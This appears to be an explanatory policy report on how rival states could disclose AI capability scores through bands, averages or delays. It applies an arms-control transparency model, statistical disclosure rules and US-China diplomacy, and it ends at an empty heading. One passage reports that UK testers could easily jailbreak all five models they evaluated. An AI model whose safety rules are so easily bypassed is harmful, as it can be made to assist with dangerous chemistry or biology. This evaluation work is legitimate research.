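# Banded, aggregated or delayed disclosure of AI capability scores between rival states

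## What states would declare, and three ways to reveal less

A capability declaration would be one state's official report to another of how capable its AI systems are. Rival states have exchanged such reports about troops and nuclear weapons so that neither side had to assume the worst about the other, but no known treaty extends the practice to AI. The declaration would give a capability score, a number that summarises how well a system does on a set of tests. An exact score could calm a rival that feared falling behind, but it could also help that rival plan, copy or race. A state that wants to calm its rival while revealing less can report a range, report an average over several systems, or report late.

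Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the strongest system in some country scores 178. It is an internal model, meaning that its developer has built it but not released it. The country's next four systems score 169, 166, 164 and 163. The government could put this to its rival in four ways:

1. Exact: "On 1 December 2026 our strongest system, built by developer X, scored 178."
2. Banded: "On 1 December 2026 our strongest system, built by developer X, scored between 170 and 180."
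3. Averaged: "On 1 December 2026 our five strongest systems scored 168 on average."
4. A year late: the exact wording again, but sent on 1 December 2027.

A band is a range of scores that a state reports in place of the exact score. The rival learns who built the system but cannot tell, for example, a 171 from a 179. Aggregation means reporting one figure, usually an average, for several models or developers. This obscures which system is strong, and even whether there is a strong one, since five systems at 168 each have the same average as one at 188 and four at 163. A delay is the agreed time between obtaining a score and disclosing it. With a one-year delay, the rival gets everything in the exact declaration, but the information is a year old.

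### What a rival gains and what it needs

An exact score helps a government decide how much to spend. A government that learns it is three points behind may decide that one more data centre will close the gap, while one that is thirty points ahead can relax. Rivals also usually know something about a developer's methods, such as which chips it has bought and what papers its staff have written, and the score lets them see whether those methods worked without having to test them themselves.

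If the score is published with the developer's name, spies and copyists can also see which company to target. Copying is already a grievance between the United States and China. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the two countries' AI talks, reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. A dated score also helps a rival decide when to act, because a state considering tighter export controls, sabotage or something worse wants to know how long it has before the other side's lead is out of reach.

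Reassurance here means a state's justified belief that its rival is not pulling ahead or breaking a limit. To have it, a state needs to know roughly how large the capability gap is. It also needs to see any jump, a rise in capability well above the recent trend, because a gap that was harmless may become dangerous within months. If the two sides have agreed on pacing (deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up), a breach would also appear as a jump. Finally, the state needs this information early enough to act on it, so the detection lag, the time before one side learns what the other has done, has to be shorter than the time a response takes.

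Disclosure is difficult because the facts that reassure a rival, such as the size of the capability gap, are largely the same facts it would use to set its budget.

### The scale

The 178 in the example is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model. A single benchmark would work badly for declarations because the best systems' scores soon bunch up near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine benchmarks without every model taking every test. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 link all three tests to one scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to fit 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way.

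The fit rests on one equation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI value), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score climbs around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs only about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and the same climb takes about 35 points. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, from the test scores alone, and attaches a margin of error to each model's result.

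Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete. If that rate still held, the ten-point band in the example would cover a fourfold range of task lengths. As for delay, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a year of progress at the frontier, the highest capability reached by any system at a given time, was about the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

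States that borrowed the index would have to freeze a version or argue about which scores were current, because a model's score shifts slightly as new models and tests are added, even when its own results have not changed. Developers can also tune a model to the tests or publish only the flattering results. Epoch AI guards against this by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but nobody can do either for a rival's internal model without access to it.

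Even an exact ECI score is already an aggregate, because it combines one system's different skills into a single number. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture a model's abilities, and that they use one for simplicity. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. An exact score therefore hides some of what a copyist would like to know, but it could also hide a system that was mediocre at most things and superb at breaking into computer networks. For that reason, a nervous rival might ask for a separate cyber score, which Epoch AI publishes for the models it can test.

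### Two conditions for a deal

An old problem in arms control is that information that reassures a rival can also weaken the state that discloses it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit weapons.

Their model has two states, A and B. B could arm in secret, and A could respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. In a deal, B refrains from arming, and A rewards it for as long as A detects no cheating. B can also open itself to monitoring, which in the model includes inspections, overflights and voluntary reports. Let τ be the chance that A detects an attempt to arm in the period when B makes it, which rises as B becomes more open.

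The *transparency requirement* is that B must not find secret cheating worthwhile:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's temptation to arm. B's effort succeeds with probability λ, brings a gain G over being caught and punished, and costs k. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The left side is what B stands to lose. S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding punishment. A can offer this value to B as a reward, and withdraws it if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious (probability λ), or if it has not yet succeeded and monitoring catches it (probability τ(1 − λ)).

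The *security requirement* is that A must not find it worthwhile to exploit what it has learned:

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)F] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what A would get by turning on B using information from monitoring, and it tends to rise with τ. The remaining terms on the left are what B would get by refusing monitoring and arming at once. B would receive 1 for the current period, minus the cost k, and then N if the effort succeeds or F if it fails. The right-hand side is the total the two can divide over all future periods. If the two outside options add up to more than that total, no division can keep both sides in the deal.

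Together, the requirements set a minimum and a maximum for τ. Suppose A needs a 60% chance of catching B, and would start to exploit its knowledge once openness passed the level that gives 80%. Any level between the two will do. If A would start to exploit at 40%, no level will do, and there is no deal even though both sides would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show that when monitoring does not harm security, a deal is always possible and the monitoring never has to be perfect. The required chance of detection is therefore below 100%, which leaves room for vaguer reports.

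Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their starkest case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors most needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and protected his life. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and war followed in 2003.

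In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection of its forces because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The Admiralty thought the low stocks were acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about them, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise of protection. A low AI capability score could similarly embarrass a government in front of its rivals and allies, so states that trail may want vague disclosure as much as states that lead.

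Coe and Vaynman offer good historical evidence that the trade-off exists. They draw on archives and captured recordings, and the arms races they cover make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This evidence cannot show how severe the trade-off would be for an AI test score, but their theory points toward a high floor for AI. The floor rises when cheating can succeed quickly, when success would matter a great deal, and when the forbidden thing looks like ordinary civilian activity. On the last point they contrast warships with cyber weapons, and AI systems are plainly more like cyber weapons.

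### Whether vaguer reports can meet both

Disclosing less about everything does not help much, because it reduces both what the rival can exploit and what reassures it. A vaguer report is useful only if it reduces the exploitable information more than the reassuring information.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) shows that this can happen. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then rejected their own proposal because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to the most sensitive American factories. The later scheme relied on intrusive inspection of only one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed nothing about the design of the others. This differs from vague disclosure because the information about compliance was exact. Both governments signed the treaty knowing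 that some violations might go undetected.

Of the options for AI scores, a band comes closest to that sensor, provided its edge is at an agreed limit. If two states have promised to stay below 180, "between 170 and 180" shows compliance and keeps the exact score private. If the limit is 175, the same band doesn't show whether the state has complied. If there is no limit and the rival only wants to know whether it is falling behind, the band may be too wide to show this when the scores are close, which is when it matters. A rival whose own best system scores 175 learns only that it is somewhere between five points ahead and five points behind.

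Averages hide the developer's name but do poorly on nearly everything else. The danger usually lies in the single strongest system, and a ten-point jump by that system raises an average of five by only two points. A rival can also recover the hidden score if the country's other four systems are on the market and have public scores. It multiplies the average of 168 by five, subtracts the public scores of 169, 166, 164 and 163, and gets 178 for the remaining system.

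A delay still reveals the capability level and the developer's identity, but it leaves the rival less time to respond. In Coe and Vaynman's set-up, suppose a secret effort has a 10% chance of success each month and the rival has no other source of news. With a twelve-month delay, the chance that the effort succeeds before the first report arrives is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. With a three-month delay, it is 27%. How well a delay protects the disclosing state depends on how quickly the information goes stale. Old scores still show which developer had the better method, and a rival can extrapolate the trend to the present.

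A vaguer report seems able to satisfy both requirements when the question is whether a rival has crossed a known threshold, but this is much harder when the question is who is ahead. Coe and Vaynman mention another option, a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether a state has complied. This works only if both sides trust the third party, and the reported American infiltration of the inspectors in Iraq remains a reason not to.

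The analogy still has one gap. In the model, the monitoring signal can miss cheating but cannot give a false alarm, and B cannot forge the signal. A declaration comes from the government that has reason to lie, and a vaguer declaration is harder to prove false.

### Where diplomacy stands

The idea of rivals sharing test results predates the current talks. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures, the usually voluntary steps states take to reduce uncertainty about each other, such as hotlines, observers at exercises and exchanges of data on troop movements. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list "dataset and evaluation sharing" among the measures the participants proposed. They also observe that states dislike agreements that expose national capabilities, and suggest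 that because safety research is largely separate from performance research, rivals can cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research to themselves. The ECI measures performance, so an exchange of ECI scores would start with the material the workshop expected states to guard.

Governments have gone no further than talks about AI risks and accidents. On 26 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was ready to keep communicating through the intergovernmental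 dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Neither Berkowitz's account of the White House fact sheet nor Xinhua's account of the Chinese statement mentions exchanging scores. Huxiu's commentary describes the channel as a way to handle clashes between the two countries without restricting their AI race, and reports a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

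On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). This is the closest the two states have come to common ground on testing. Agreeing on how to test would give them a shared scale, which is part of what a declaration needs, without requiring either to disclose any results.

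Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. AsiaOne's report does not mention scores or make clear whether the formal dialogue convened or the incident channel opened. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

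## What bands, averages and delays hide in published AI scores

There are no declarations to study, so the best available evidence on what each option would hide is the public record of ECI scores. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The first was OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier record-setting models, which were not reasoning models.

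If scores rise 14 points a year, a 5-point band covers about 4.3 months of progress and a 10-point band about 8.6 months. A 12-month delay hides 14 points of progress, nearly three times the width of the 5-point band. These figures overstate how much stays hidden from a rival, because it can combine a vague report with other information. They also depend on the exact score being precise.

### How much precision an exact score has to lose

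Epoch AI publishes most scores with a 90% interval, a range that should contain the model's true value nine times in ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which held the record in the summer of 2026, scored 162.5 with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A 5-point band would be narrower than this interval, which spans more than 6 points.

The margins vary a good deal. In Epoch AI's older data, whose newest model dates from December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an interval of 6.9 points, from 151.5 to 158.4. By September 2026 that interval had shrunk to 3.8 points, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, then almost a year old, still had one of 17 points.

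A short calculation shows what a band adds to this. Suppose a state reports only a band of width w, and the rival guesses the midpoint. If the score is equally likely to lie anywhere in the band, the average squared miss is w²/12, and the typical miss is its square root:

rounding error = w / √12

A 5-point band adds a typical error of 1.4 points, and a 10-point band adds 2.9 points. If errors follow a bell curve, the score's own typical error is the width of its 90% interval divided by 3.29, which is 2.0 points for Fable 5. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so with a 5-point band the rival's total error would be √(2.0² + 1.4²), or 2.4 points.

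| Model | Error of the exact score | With a 5-point band | With a 10-point band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (September 2026 data) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

A 5-point band would therefore hide little from a rival about a model like Fable 5 and more about a well-measured one. A government with full access to its own country's models could run more tests than Epoch AI can, so its score might be more precise than any public one, in which case a band would hide more.

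Published scores also change. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. By November 2026 its score was 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A 5-point band from 165 to 170 would have included both scores, so the revision would not have shown.

Epoch AI had meanwhile switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which treats each model's capability as a range of possible values, each with its own probability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that this gives better-justified margins and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that, under the new method, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A government could therefore be unsure which of two leading systems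 was stronger even if it had their exact scores.

The change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. But small choices in the method still matter, including how it clips perfect test results (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

Exact scores may also become less precise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

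A deeper objection to bands of equal width is that they may not represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, meaning a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that we can use benchmark results to rank models but not to measure how much better one is than another. If Lewis is right, one 5-point band might cover a trivial improvement and the next a dangerous one.

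A model with a high score may also lack the abilities a rival state fears. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models with the highest ECI scores, but none met the organisation's standard for an employee. For bands to match real differences in danger, states would have to set the edges by what systems can do, and the edges would probably not be evenly spaced.

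### The gap between the United States and China

In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the best American model was Fable 5 at 162.5, and the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 157.3. The gap of 5.2 points equals about 4.4 months of progress. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for the gap is roughly 1 to 9 points, or one to eight months.

The true gap may be larger than the scores suggest. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. The estimate is also out of date, since the American record rose to 174 in November and Chinese developers have released new models.

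News reports usually give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (cited in ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3% in October.

Nobody can convert these figures into ECI points, because the ECI scale has an arbitrary zero point, which makes percentages of a score meaningless. The 5.2-point gap is 3.2% of Fable 5's score. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5's score at 50 instead of 150 and shifted every other score down by the same 100 points, the same gap would be 8.2%. A declaration would have to give the gap in points or in months of progress.

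Each government knows its own country's score, so a band leaves it unsure only about the other side's. Suppose China had reported Kimi K3 as "between 155 and 160". The United States, at 162.5, would have known that it led by 2.5 to 7.5 points, or two to six months. With a 10-point band from 150 to 160, the lead could have been 2.5 to 12.5 points, or two to eleven months, which is too vague for a government deciding whether its lead would survive a six-month pause.

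### When a score crosses the edge of a band

The rounding error describes a single report. A series of reports gives away more, particularly when the band changes.

A hypothetical country reports its best score every three months in 5-point bands, with edges at 165, 170 and 175. The score grows at the trend rate of 3.5 points a quarter. When the reported band changes from "165 to 170" to "170 to 175", the rival learns that the score passed 170 in the last three months. At the trend rate, the score can be at most 3.5 points past that edge, so it lies between 170 and 173.5.

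When a score crosses into a new band, a rival can generally estimate it to within one reporting period's growth, if that growth is less than the width of the band. With monthly reports, that range is only 1.2 points. The rival can then add 1.2 points a month and follow the score closely until growth departs from the trend. It learns just as much from a crossing into a wider band, such as "170 to 180". Wider bands only make crossings rarer, about one every 8.6 months for a 10-point band.

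The country could avoid this by waiting at least 4.3 months between reports. A move into a new 5-point band would then no longer help the rival place the score more precisely within that band. But the rival would also learn of a jump later.

In practice, the record score rises in steps, as developers release new models. The 13 models in Epoch AI's fit made 12 steps, averaging 2.2 points. The largest was 6.0 points, from o1-mini to o1 in late 2024. A rival that saw the band change could therefore guess that the new score was probably within two or three points of the band's edge, though the guess would be wrong after an unusually large step.

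### The rise of November 2026

Such a step came on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart and colleagues report that it scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. If the United States had been declaring its best public score in bands, what would a rival have seen?

With 5-point bands and edges at multiples of five, the report would have changed from "165 to 170" to "170 to 175". The rival would have known that the score had risen, but the rise could have been anything from a fraction of a point (169.9 to 170.1, for example) to 10 points.

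With 10-point bands, what the report shows depends on where the edges fall. If they are at 160, 170 and 180, the reported band changes, but readers can tell only that the score rose by up to 20 points. If they are at 165 and 175, both scores lie in the same band and the report does not change. If the edges are set without regard to the scores, a 5-point rise has a 50% chance of crossing one.

A band crossing is also weak evidence of a jump, because ordinary growth produces crossings too. With 5-point bands, three months of trend growth crosses an edge 70% of the time and a 5-point rise always does, so a crossing is only about 1.4 times as likely after the larger rise. With 10-point bands, the chances are 35% and 50%, which gives the same ratio. A crossing in a monthly report is stronger evidence, because a 5-point rise within a month is about 4.3 times as likely to cross an edge as a month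 of ordinary growth.

The clearest sign of a large rise would be a skipped band, such as a move from "165 to 170" straight to "175 to 180", which means the score rose by more than 5 points. But skips are also unreliable, because a 7-point rise would skip a 5-point band only 40% of the time and could never skip a 10-point band.

Even with the exact score, people could disagree about whether Fable 5.2 broke from the trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June 2026, reaches 168.0 on 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record model. Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend but still just inside the range. Bogaart and colleagues call the rise notable but warn that it is a single data point. A treaty that treated every rise above the trend as a breach would produce false alarms even with perfect disclosure.

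### Averages and how to undo them

Averaging scores over five models shrinks a jump in one model's score by a factor of 5. If the errors are independent, it shrinks random error by a factor of only 2.2 (the square root of five), so the jump becomes 2.2 times smaller relative to the error.

The rules for choosing which models to count also affect the average. In an invented example, a country's five strongest systems score 169, 166, 165, 164 and 163, an average of 165.4. If a new model scoring 174 replaces the 169, the average rises to 166.4. If the developer keeps the older model in service, the new one pushes out the 163 instead, and the average rises to 167.6. Keeping the older model therefore more than doubles the new model's effect on the average, from 1.0 to 2.2 points.

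An average can understate a country's best model by several points. In the September 2026 data, counting only each developer's best model, the five strongest American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta) average 158.5, which is 4.0 points below Fable 5, the top American model. The five strongest Chinese developers (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax) average 153.7, which is 3.6 points below Kimi K3, the top Chinese model. The gap between the averages is 4.8 points, close to the 5.2 between the best models, because the two countries' scores were spread out in similar ways. Exchanging averages would therefore have given a fair picture of the gap that summer, but it would have been misleading if one country had a single system far ahead of its others.

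A rival can recover a single unknown score by subtraction, as in the example of the 178. In general, for n models with an average of m,

hidden score = n × m − sum of the known scores

If five models average 168 and the four public ones scored 169, 166, 165 and 164 (invented figures), the fifth, internal model must have scored 176.

Rounding the average hides a single score better than one might expect, because the uncertainty in that score is the rounding step times the number of models. If "168" means anything from 167.5 to 168.5, the five scores add up to between 837.5 and 842.5, and the hidden score lies between 173.5 and 178.5, the equivalent of a 5-point band. Rounding to the nearest 5 would turn 168 into 170 and leave the hidden score anywhere between 173.5 and 198.5, a range wide enough to hide it very well but too wide to reassure anyone.

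A second internal model also makes the first one's score harder to work out. Suppose only the scores of 169, 166 and 165 are public. The two hidden scores then add up to 340, so they average 170. Both might be 170, or one might be 176 and the other 164. If the rival has reason to think that neither is below 164, it knows that the higher one is between 170 and 176.

Subtraction also reveals changes. If the average of the five scores rises from 168 to 169 while the four public scores stay the same, the hidden model has gained 5 points, so the rival can see the jump that the average was supposed to dilute. An average with only one unknown score is therefore almost as reassuring to the rival, and almost as revealing, as publishing the exact score.

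### The rules that statistical agencies use

Statistical agencies have long faced this problem when they publish figures for industries with few firms. Their simplest safeguard is to publish a total only if it covers a minimum number of firms, commonly three. If a total covers only two, either firm can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

Requiring a minimum number of firms is not enough when one firm is much larger than the others, so agencies add dominance rules. Under one version, the agency withholds a total if the largest one or two firms account for more than a set share of it. Under another, the p-percent rule, it withholds the total if the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure to within p percent. Suppose four firms have sales of 80, 15, 3 and 2. The second-largest firm subtracts its own 15 from the total of 100 and gets 85, which is within 6.3% of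 the largest firm's true figure. If the agency has set p at 10, it withholds the total.

If a minimum of three applied to AI, a country with two leading developers could not declare their average. Without that rule, suppose the two have internal models at 178 and 170 (again, invented scores) and the government declares an average of 174. The weaker developer can double 174, subtract 170 and learn its competitor's score, and so can any foreign intelligence service with a spy in the weaker company.

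With three developers, each learns only the average of the other two, which satisfies the rule. But a rival that already knows one score, through espionage or because the model is on the market, has only two unknown scores left. A sensible version of the rule would count only the scores the rival does not know. The average in the earlier example would then have one contributor instead of five.

The government could reach the minimum by including weaker developers in the average. In the United States in August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were within a point of each other and Google was third, more than 4 points lower. Adding Google, xAI and Meta would have made the two leaders harder to identify, but it would also have lowered the average further below the scores of the systems that worry a rival most.

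Dominance rules work badly for AI capability scores. Agencies designed them for sales or output, where one firm can supply 80% of a total. Five ECI scores near 168 each make up about 20% of their sum, so no score would look dominant, even one 20 points ahead of the others. Shares of a total are meaningless on this scale anyway, for the same reason that percentages are. The p-percent rule is easier to adapt if the margin is in points. A state could refuse to publish any average from which an informed rival could work out an internal model's score to within, say, 5 points.

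When agencies withhold a figure, they also withhold other figures from which a reader could calculate it. AI declarations would lack this safeguard too, because anyone with access to a model on the market can test it, whatever the government withholds.

### What a delay hides from a rival that knows the trend

A rival that receives old scores can estimate current ones by adding the expected growth. Public data show that in August 2025, the best model known to a rival with year-old reports would have been Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130. The rival would have expected a record of about 136 if it had added the 6 points a year that Epoch AI later fitted to that period. But reasoning models had arrived during the delay, and GPT-5, released that month, scored 150, which was 14 points above the estimate.

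A year later the same method would have worked well. The rival would have started from GPT-5's 150, added 14 points and expected 164. The actual record in early August 2026 was 162.5. Delay hid 14 points in the first year but less than 2 in the second, when growth stayed close to the trend.

The length of the delay may matter little for estimating the current record. On 1 December 2026, a rival with a three-month delay would have had Fable 5's score of 162.5 and expected a record of 166. With a twelve-month delay, it would have had Gemini 3 Pro's 153 and expected 167. The actual record was 174, so both estimates were well short, and the older data did slightly better by luck. Neither set of data included the new models that had pushed the record above the trend.

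Epoch AI's own forecast ranges also suggest that a delay of several months adds little uncertainty. For a new record model on 9 June 2026, the date of the last model in the fit, the 90% range is 8.0 points wide. By 1 January 2027, nearly seven months later, it widens to 10.1 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of models around the line and from errors in the scores, both of which would exist without any delay.

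But the ranges hold only if the line stays straight, and past scores don't establish that it will. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of growth curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The main test was how well each curve predicted scores up to six months ahead. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best overall, but several accelerating curves also did well. The report concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

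The resulting error grows with the delay. If growth had risen from 14 to 20 points a year (an invented figure), a rival still assuming 14 would estimate the current score 1.5 points too low with a three-month delay and 6 points too low with a twelve-month delay. A long delay is thus most effective at hiding an acceleration, which a worried rival would most want to know about.

A rival that understands this may prepare for a score above the trend. Using the forecast for 12 November 2026, a cautious government would have planned for 174, the top of the range, rather than 168, the middle. That year, its caution would have been right. In a year when growth stayed on trend, it would have planned for a score 6 points too high.

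### The three options compared

The table shows how the rise from 169 to 174 would look to a rival on 1 December 2026 under each option. The averages use invented scores of 166, 165, 164 and 163 for the country's next four systems. The delay rows use the real records of 1 September 2026 and 1 December 2025.

| Declaration | What the rival learns | What reassurance loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | The best system is at 174, up 5 points | Nothing beyond the score's own error |
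| 5-point band | 170 to 175, after a rise of up to 10 points | A crossing looks much like ordinary growth |
| 10-point band | 170 to 180, or no change if the edges are at 165 and 175 | Half of all 5-point rises leave no sign, and the gap is uncertain by 8.6 months of progress |
| Average of five, other four scores secret | The average rose from 165.4 to 166.4 | The level of the best system, and four-fifths of the jump |
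| Average of five, other four scores public | 174, by subtraction | Almost nothing, but little stays secret |
| 3-month delay | 162.5 in September, so about 166 now | Three months' warning of the jump |
| 12-month delay | 153 a year ago, so about 167 now | A year's warning of the jump |

States could also combine the options, but each one would add to the information lost. With 5-point bands and a three-month delay, the rival would have received "160 to 165" on 1 December, added 3.5 points for growth and placed the record between 163.5 and 168.5. The true figure was more than 5 points above the top of that range, though a 5-point band sent promptly would have contained it.

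## How AI companies and test institutes already withhold precision

AI companies and government test institutes already face a milder form of this problem. They want regulators and the public to believe what they report about dangerous capabilities, but they don't want competitors to learn much from it. So they announce levels instead of scores, leave models unnamed, publish conclusions without the evidence, or release data late and in units that nobody else can use. Outsiders try to work out what was withheld, and how much they can recover is a rough test of how well each method hides it.

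### Risk levels in place of scores

The risk level in a company's safety framework is the closest thing to a band in current use. The framework lists the capabilities the developer would consider dangerous and the precautions each would trigger. The company sets thresholds in advance and announces which side of them a new model falls on. It may also publish some test results, but the precautions depend on the level.

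A safety level can reveal very little about a model's capability score. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced stricter precautions for Claude Opus 4, meant for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could do this, but had not established that it could. A level assigned as a precaution may therefore be higher than the model's capabilities warrant, whereas a band from 170 to 180 contains the true score.

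A single threshold also gives no warning until a model reaches it. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold below each danger threshold. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the danger threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly uses two lines to sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The yellow line marks early warning signs, and the red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. The laboratory placed the recent frontier models it tested in the green and yellow zones.

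Companies could report such zones to governments, and governments could exchange them. From "yellow for cyber", a rival would learn that a dangerous system might be near, but not its score or developer. Because the zones' edges depend on what a system can do, they can also follow real differences in danger, which bands of equal width may not. But two states that are both in yellow can't tell from the zones which of them is ahead, and a report is only as reliable as the judgment about which zone a model belongs in.

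That judgment is hardest near the edge of a band, as Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 showed. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true factor above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

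The public wording fitted the central estimate, but it would have fitted a factor of 1.2 equally well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, on her reading, the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

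States that exchanged zones would have the same arguments with less goodwill. They could avoid some of them by also declaring the chance that the true value lies past the zone's edge. A government would find it awkward to sign "below the limit, with a 45% chance of being above it", but that statement is much more useful to a rival than "below the limit".

### Unnamed and pooled models

In May 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which gave test results for five models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Several models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Testers could easily jailbreak all five, meaning they could get the models to ignore their safety rules.

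Readers knew that the models came from major developers, but not which colour stood for which model. They could not find out by repeating the chemistry and biology test, because the institute kept the questions private. ECI averages lack this protection, because anyone can test the models on the market and subtract their scores to infer the rest.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) pools two years of tests on more than 30 models. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, for example, models succeeded about 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time in 2025. Readers can see how fast the field is improving, but not which company is ahead or whether any company has a large lead.

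That is enough for an institute that wants to warn its own public, but it would be of little use as a declaration to a rival. The rival can already follow the general pace from public models and wants to know about the strongest model. The method protects developers' identities well because it leaves out the information a rival needs for reassurance.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

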